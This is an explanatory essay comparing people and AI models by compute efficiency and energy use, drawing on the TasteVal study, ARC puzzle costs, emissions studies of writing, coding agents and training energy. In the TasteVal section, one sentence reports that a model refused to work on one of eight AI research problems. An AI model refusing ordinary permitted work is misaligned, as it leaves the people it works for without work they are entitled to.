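*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares people and models without using wages, by limiting both to the same amount of experimental compute. Each participant had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to work on an AI research problem. The eight problems covered subjects such as selecting training data and adapting existing models. Participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, did the programming for everyone. People and models also had the same overall time limit, 120 hours.

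At least two of the 24 experts worked on each problem, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best expert attempt on each problem served as the human baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the compute the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours and the model reached the same score in 20, the multiplier is 2.

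Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it would typically match 40 hours of an expert's work in about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differed so much between problems. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight problems, so its average covers the other seven.

The baseline is demanding because it is the best of about three expert attempts per problem (24 experts, eight problems), while the model's figure is an average over six runs per problem. A typical expert would presumably do worse against Opus 5.5 than the baseline did.

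The multiplier is partly indirect, though. Once a model passes the expert's best score, comparing the two no longer shows how far ahead the model gets. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0, then use Opus 5.0's results against the experts to convert the figure into a comparison with the experts.

Comparing people and models by their use of a shared resource avoids several of the problems with comparing them by money. An hour on an H100 is the same for both, and it doesn't depend on a price list, the choice of profession or the country where the expert lives. AI laboratories also need H100 time for their research, so using less of it has practical value.

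However, the multiplier doesn't include the model's tokens or the expert's working hours. Within the time limit, a model can think for any length of time between experiments, as it can between moves in ARC-AGI-3. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking while its experiments ran, using up to 200,000 tokens at a time. It used compute 1.38 times as efficiently as the ordinary version, a difference that could be due to chance, but its total cost was 53% higher.

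Opus 5.5's cost advantage was much larger than 2.3. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary at $119 an hour and chip time at $2.50 an hour. Chip time, which TasteVal holds equal, cost only $100 for the full 40 hours, about a third of the model's total and 1% of the expert's. It would matter far more in a laboratory whose experiments use thousands of chips, but the study tested only one chip at a time. A multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same hardware, which isn't the same as needing half as many chips.

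The problems also suited the models because every participant could check progress against a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts in the baseline had still seen their scores, so 0.54 understates how well the model would do against people working under the same conditions. With only four problems, the drop could also be due to chance.

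Measuring efficiency instead of final results makes recent progress look much faster. From December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier doubled every 3 months, while their final scores relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period from 2023. Diminishing returns are a likely reason. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a small improvement, a model that starts out slightly better can reach the same score in half the time, even if its final result is only a little higher.

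## Energy: the brain's 20 watts and the data centre

Energy comparisons can favour people or AI by a wide margin, depending on what they count. In September 2026 ARC Prize counted only the energy used by its human testers' brains, at 20 watts each, and put the cost at 0.067 cents a game. GPT-6 Astra's highest-scoring run cost $342 a game, about 510,000 times as much.

That ratio compares an electricity cost with a market price, which covers much more than electricity. If both sides count only electricity, the ratio falls to roughly 4,000, and including more of the person's energy use than the brain's lowers it further. For some tasks, such as writing a page of text, AI probably uses less energy than a person, even if only the person's brain is counted.

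### From a bill to kilowatt-hours

If OpenAI had spent the whole $342 on electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, it would have bought 1,710 kilowatt-hours, but the energy actually used must be far lower. Calculating it requires the number of tokens of each kind and the energy OpenAI's machines use per token, which depends on the hardware and how busy it is.

Published estimates allow a rough conversion. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collects 134 estimates of the energy AI systems use and lists per-token figures by the analyst Simon Couch: 1,950 watt-hours (Wh) per million output tokens and 390 per million fresh input tokens. GPT-6 Astra cost $50 and $10 per million, respectively. A dollar therefore buys 39 Wh of computing whether it goes on input or output, and

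$$\$342 \times 39 \text{ Wh per dollar} \approx 13.3 \text{ kWh}$$

That electricity would cost $2.67, less than 1% of the bill. A tester's brain uses 3.3 Wh in ten minutes, which gives the ratio of 4,000. But Couch's figures were for coding agents and are based on other estimates, not measurements, so the result could easily be several times too high or too low.

The token count for o3-preview is known, so its energy use can be estimated without relying on its price. At Couch's energy rate for output tokens, its 335,000 tokens per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle would take 0.65 kilowatt-hours, or 13 cents of electricity. The 57 million tokens at the larger setting would take 111 kilowatt-hours, or $22.

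When ARC Prize announced those results in 2024, Chollet wrote that people solve such puzzles while using "mere cents in energy". That is far too much for electricity, because one cent's worth would run a brain for two and a half hours, but it makes more sense as the price of food. A body running at 100 watts uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. If a day's food costs $10, that energy costs $4.17 per kilowatt-hour, about 20 times the price of electricity, and six minutes of work on a puzzle costs 4 cents.

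### One grid puzzle under several boundaries

People took an average of 2.7 minutes on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The table shows how much energy that represents as the accounting boundary widens:

| What the human figure covers | Average power | Energy per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 W | 0.9 Wh |
| Whole body | 100 W | 4.5 Wh |
| Body and laptop | 175 W | 7.9 Wh |
| Body, desktop computer and lighting | 320 W | 14.4 Wh |
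| A US resident's home electricity | 507 W | 23 Wh |
| All energy used per US resident | 10,070 W | 453 Wh |

*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) gives the figures for the brain and body. The computers' 75 and 200 watts and the last two rows come from the emissions studies discussed below. The 20 watts for lighting is an assumption. The last row includes all of a country's energy uses, such as transport and industry.

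A brain also handles sight and body temperature while it solves a puzzle. Olin-Ammentorp still counts the full 20 watts because those functions aren't optional. That is reasonable, but a brain can't work without a body either, so the same argument supports using the whole body's 100 watts.

For the machine, one of the contest entries described earlier provides a useful example. It solved 87% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on four Nvidia L4 chips in twelve hours. Nvidia rates each chip at 72 watts, so the four could use at most 3.46 kilowatt-hours, or 14.4 Wh for each of 240 puzzles. (If the run covered only 120 puzzles, the figure doubles.)

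Chips are only part of a data centre. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the rest for Google's Gemini assistant. The second column below applies their proportions to the contest entry, which is a crude approximation because the hardware is different:

| What the machine figure covers | Median Gemini prompt | ARC-AGI-2 puzzle |
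|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh | 14.4 Wh |
| Plus processors and memory | 0.20 Wh | 20.6 Wh |
| Plus cooling and power conversion | 0.22 Wh | 22.6 Wh |
| Plus idle machines kept in reserve | 0.24 Wh | 24.7 Wh |

Depending on which rows are compared, the result ranges from the machine using 27 times as much energy as the person to the person using 31 times as much as the machine. The fairest comparison is probably between the machine's full total and the person's body, computer and lighting, since both include the equipment that has to run during the work. On that comparison, the machine uses 1.7 times as much energy per attempt, but about 1.2 times as much per solved puzzle because it succeeds more often than the average tester.

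Even that comparison includes idle time for the data centre but not for the person. Google's reserve machines add about a tenth to the energy of a prompt, while a person who works 40 hours a week is "idle" for the other 128. Spreading the whole week's energy over the working hours would multiply the body's 4.5 Wh by 4.2, to 19 Wh.

A large commercial model may use more than the contest entry. At Couch's rate, 20,000 reasoning tokens take 39 Wh.

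### Short prompts and long reasoning

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt is for May 2025 and excludes training, outside networks and the user's device. If someone spends a minute reading the answer on a 75-watt laptop, the laptop uses 1.25 Wh, about five times Google's figure.

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, to match earlier studies that measured only chips. Leaving out the other equipment lowers the figure from 0.24 Wh to 0.14 Wh. The further drop to 0.10 Wh comes from using only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. The energy per prompt had also fallen 33-fold in a year, so a figure can become outdated quickly.

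Long reasoning uses far more, and estimates of it vary much more widely. The table converts several of them into the time a brain or body could run on the same energy:

| AI output | Energy | Brain, at 20 W | Body, at 100 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Short chat answer, Bahi's reference value | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Reasoning problem, chips only | 1.3 Wh | 4 minutes | 46 seconds |
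| Reasoning answer, Bahi's reference value | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| AIME problem, whole server | 87 Wh | 4.4 hours | 52 minutes |

Bahi adjusts published energy estimates so that they all count the server and cooling but not idle machines. After this adjustment, five estimates for ordinary answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and similar systems agree within a factor of 1.8. The ten estimates for reasoning answers range from 1.1 to 34 Wh, and nine of them come from a single modelling study.

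The third row comes from *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), which measured open models on Nvidia's B200 chips and found that a reasoning problem took 25 times as much energy as a chat reply. The last row is from *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), which measured a whole server and found that the AI chips used only 59% of the energy. The same model still used 50 Wh per AIME problem with its thinking mode switched off, because it still wrote thousands of tokens.

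An AIME contestant has about 12 minutes per problem. In that time, the brain uses 4 Wh and the whole body 20 Wh. A typical reasoning answer uses about as much energy as the contestant's brain, while the server measurement is 22 times the brain's energy use.

A likely reason for that high measurement is that the server handled few requests at once. A chip has to load the model's parameters from memory for every token, but it can share that work among a batch of requests. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token as

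$$E(b) \approx \frac{mb + k}{b}$$

where $b$ is the number of requests in the batch, $k$ is the shared energy cost of loading the model, and $m$ is the additional energy for each request. With invented values of 30 joules for $k$ and 0.5 for $m$, a token costs 30.5 joules when the chip serves one user and just under 1 joule when it serves 64. A brain has no equivalent saving, since nobody can solve 64 unrelated puzzles at once.

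Long reasoning also uses more energy per token because it limits batching. The model stores data about the text so far, and as this data grows, fewer requests fit on the chip together. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that tokens near the end of long outputs took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those near the beginning. Multiplying the number of tokens in a long reasoning trace by a per-token figure from short answers would therefore underestimate its energy use.

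The extra energy doesn't always improve the result. The same study compared 44 pairs of runs that differed only in reasoning mode. In eight pairs, reasoning used more energy and lowered the score. The gains were generally smallest where the model already did well without reasoning.

### Writing a page

The best-known comparison of people and AI producing the same output is of their carbon emissions. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a person per page of text and 310 to 2,900 times less per illustration.

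"The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans" estimates that a ChatGPT query emits 2.2 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, of which 1.84 grams is the query's share of training emissions. For the human writer, it assumes a speed of 300 words an hour, a figure attributed to Mark Twain, so a 250-word page takes about 50 minutes. It then counts 50 minutes' worth of a resident's entire annual footprint, including heating and travel, as the emissions from writing the page. This comes to 1,400 grams for a US resident and 180 grams for a resident of India.

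The paper reports that ChatGPT emits 1,100 times less than the American writer. Dividing 1,400 by 2.2 gives about 640, so the published ratio must include another adjustment, perhaps because a query can produce more than one page.

The illustration figures follow the same method. An average price of $200 and an hourly rate of $62.50 imply 3.2 hours of work per picture, which comes to 5,500 grams for an American. The estimate for the image generator Midjourney is 1.9 grams, but that covers only the computation for the picture, not training.

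In the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression about the state-of-the-art*, Stefan Pauliuk considers the study's largest flaw to be what it counts toward a human writer's impact. Pauliuk argues that holidays, home heating and public services have nothing to do with writing a page, and would count only things like food and the office space used. Pauliuk also objects that people often generate several AI drafts and keep one, whereas a human writing speed already includes time for revision, but doesn't dispute that AI does better per page.

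In the study, running a laptop while the person writes emits 27 grams, 12 times as much as the ChatGPT query. Counting all the emissions from the writer's life during that time, rather than just the laptop's, therefore explains a factor of about 50 in the result, but ChatGPT emits less even without it.

A larger inconsistency is that the study leaves the AI's user out of the headline comparison. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate that an American who spends a minute writing the prompt and four seconds waiting for the answer has a footprint of 30 grams in that time. Including it raises the footprint of the AI page to about 32 grams and cuts the ratio from 640 to 43. Adding another minute to read the page would roughly halve the ratio again. Under this method, the comparison mostly measures how many human minutes each way of writing takes.

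Tomlinson answered sceptics that AI should be compared with a human collaborator. If AI is compared with a word processor, Tomlinson told UC Irvine (2023), "it's a train wreck". This doesn't address the objection to counting the footprint of the writer's holidays towards the page, which someone can hold while accepting the comparison with a human.

Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, defend the broad boundary. They argue that an employer is "renting a portion of that person's life" and that a salary pays for much more than the calories used in typing. The weakness in the analogy is that the person's home still needs heating if the employer uses AI instead. Wages help determine who is responsible for an existing footprint, but most of that footprint remains when AI replaces the writer.

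Their own calculation is narrower than the one in the first study. For energy, they charge the writer only for home electricity, and they compare it with an open model, Llama-3-70B, which uses 19.5 Wh to write 500 words. At 300 words an hour, the person needs 100 minutes. The table adds the boundaries used for the grid puzzle:

| What the human figure covers | Energy for 500 words | Compared with Llama-3-70B |
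|---|---|---|
| Brain | 33 Wh | 1.7 times |
| Whole body | 167 Wh | 8.5 times |
| Body and laptop | 292 Wh | 15 times |
| Home electricity, India | 66 Wh | 3.4 times |
| Home electricity, US | 850 Wh | 44 times |
| All energy used per US resident | 16,800 Wh | 860 times |

The Indian figure averages 40 watts, less than half of what the body itself uses. Energy accounting that looks broad can therefore give a lower total than counting food alone. The gap between the American and Indian ratios reflects differences between households more than anything about writing.

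Here even the brain alone uses more energy than the model, whereas on the grid puzzle the model used 16 times as much as the brain. The main reason is how much human time each token replaces. Llama writes about 670 tokens for a task that takes a person 100 minutes, or about 7 tokens per minute of human work. A model that uses 20,000 tokens on a puzzle that takes a person 2.7 minutes writes about 7,400 per minute of human work. At Couch's rate, a model uses less energy than a brain if it needs fewer than about 170 tokens per minute of human work, and less than a whole body if it needs fewer than about 850.

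People use less energy per word when speaking than when writing. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a brain uses 6 joules per word when speaking at 200 words a minute, and finds that twelve open models use less, but only when they run in large batches. At Mark Twain's writing speed, the brain would use 240 joules per word, a 40-fold difference that comes entirely from composing rather than talking.

### Programming

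For programming, the energy comparison depends on whether AI replaces the developer's time or adds to it. Bahi gives 150 Wh for one task delegated to a coding agent, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. A developer's body and desktop computer together use 300 watts, so the agent uses less energy if it saves the developer more than half an hour, after subtracting the time spent instructing it and checking its work.

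A full day of coding agents uses 2,150 Wh in Bahi's database, while a developer's eight-hour day at the desk uses 2,400 Wh. If the developer stays at the desk to supervise the agents, total energy use rises by about 90%, so the energy per piece of finished work falls only if output rises by more than that.

These estimates are much less certain than Google's. They come from two people's usage logs and depend on how much energy a model needs to reread stored text, which no provider discloses. One of the two tried values from 1% to 25% of the energy needed to read new text.

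### Training and upbringing

The puzzle and writing figures above, apart from those of Tomlinson and colleagues, exclude the solver's training. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to comparisons that include an AI model's training but not a person's. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, according to Fortune (2026), citing 20 years of life and food, and the evolution of the roughly 100 billion people who came before.

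Outlook Business' *Sam Altman argues AI training is energy-efficient* reports that Altman considered it unfair to compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. He thought a fair comparison would leave out training for both AI and people, and that AI had "probably" caught up with people in energy per answer once trained. That is plausible for short answers, because the 0.34 Wh used for a chatbot answer would power the brain for about a minute, and many questions people put to a chatbot would take them longer than that to answer.

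Gizmodo reported that the public response was less favourable, and described the comparison as one between a young industry and the whole of civilisation. The appeal to evolution is also weak because language models learned from text that people wrote. If our ancestors' energy use counts towards the human total, it also counts towards the AI total.

Olin-Ammentorp counts the energy used for learning by both people and models. A body running at 100 watts for 25 years uses 22 megawatt-hours, about as much as training a model with 10 billion parameters. Larger models need far more. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, equal to the food energy needed to raise 73 people to age 20. But if the count includes all the energy used per US resident, raising one person to age 20 takes 1,764 megawatt-hours, more than training GPT-3.

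These totals mean little until someone divides them by how much work the training makes possible. Assume that a person works 80,000 hours in a career:

| Training or upbringing | Spread over | Share per use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 300 million queries | 4.3 Wh per query |
| GPT-3 | 30 billion queries | 0.04 Wh per query |
| Person, food energy for 20 years | 80,000 hours | 9.9 Wh per 2.7-minute puzzle |
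| Person, all US energy use for 20 years | 80,000 hours | 990 Wh per 2.7-minute puzzle |

The first row assumes, as Tomlinson and colleagues' study does, that OpenAI retrained the model every month and served 10 million queries a day. The second uses a billion a day, the volume OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in December 2024. At that volume, the study's estimate for a ChatGPT query would fall from 2.2 grams to 0.4, and the American writer's figure would go from 640 times as large to 3,500 times. Counting both the model's training and the person's upbringing therefore tends to favour a popular model, because one training run serves all its users, while each person is raised separately.

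When few people use a model, its training energy is spread over fewer answers, and reasoning models need additional training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) compares two versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The training specific to the reasoning version took about 97,000 chip-hours, compared with 7,100 for the ordinary version. Most of the energy was used to generate long practice solutions with the model. At 600 watts per chip, 97,000 hours use about 58 megawatt-hours. This adds 58 Wh to each answer if the model gives a million answers, or 0.06 Wh if it gives a billion.

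Ren and colleagues leave out the energy used to train the model and to educate the person. They argue that the training share is small for a widely used model, and that nobody outside the companies knows how many times a model is used, which is needed to calculate the share. A more basic reason is that this energy has already been used by the time someone gives the next task to a model or a person, so the choice doesn't change it.

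That argument works for a single task, but less well for the decision to build another model. Companies train models because they expect people to use them, and more use encourages more training, whereas parents raise children for reasons unrelated to solving grid puzzles. This is a good reason to count training but not ordinary upbringing, as Tomlinson and colleagues did, when estimating how much energy AI adds to the world's total. The extra years someone spends training for a profession are more like a model's training, since that person might otherwise have done something else.
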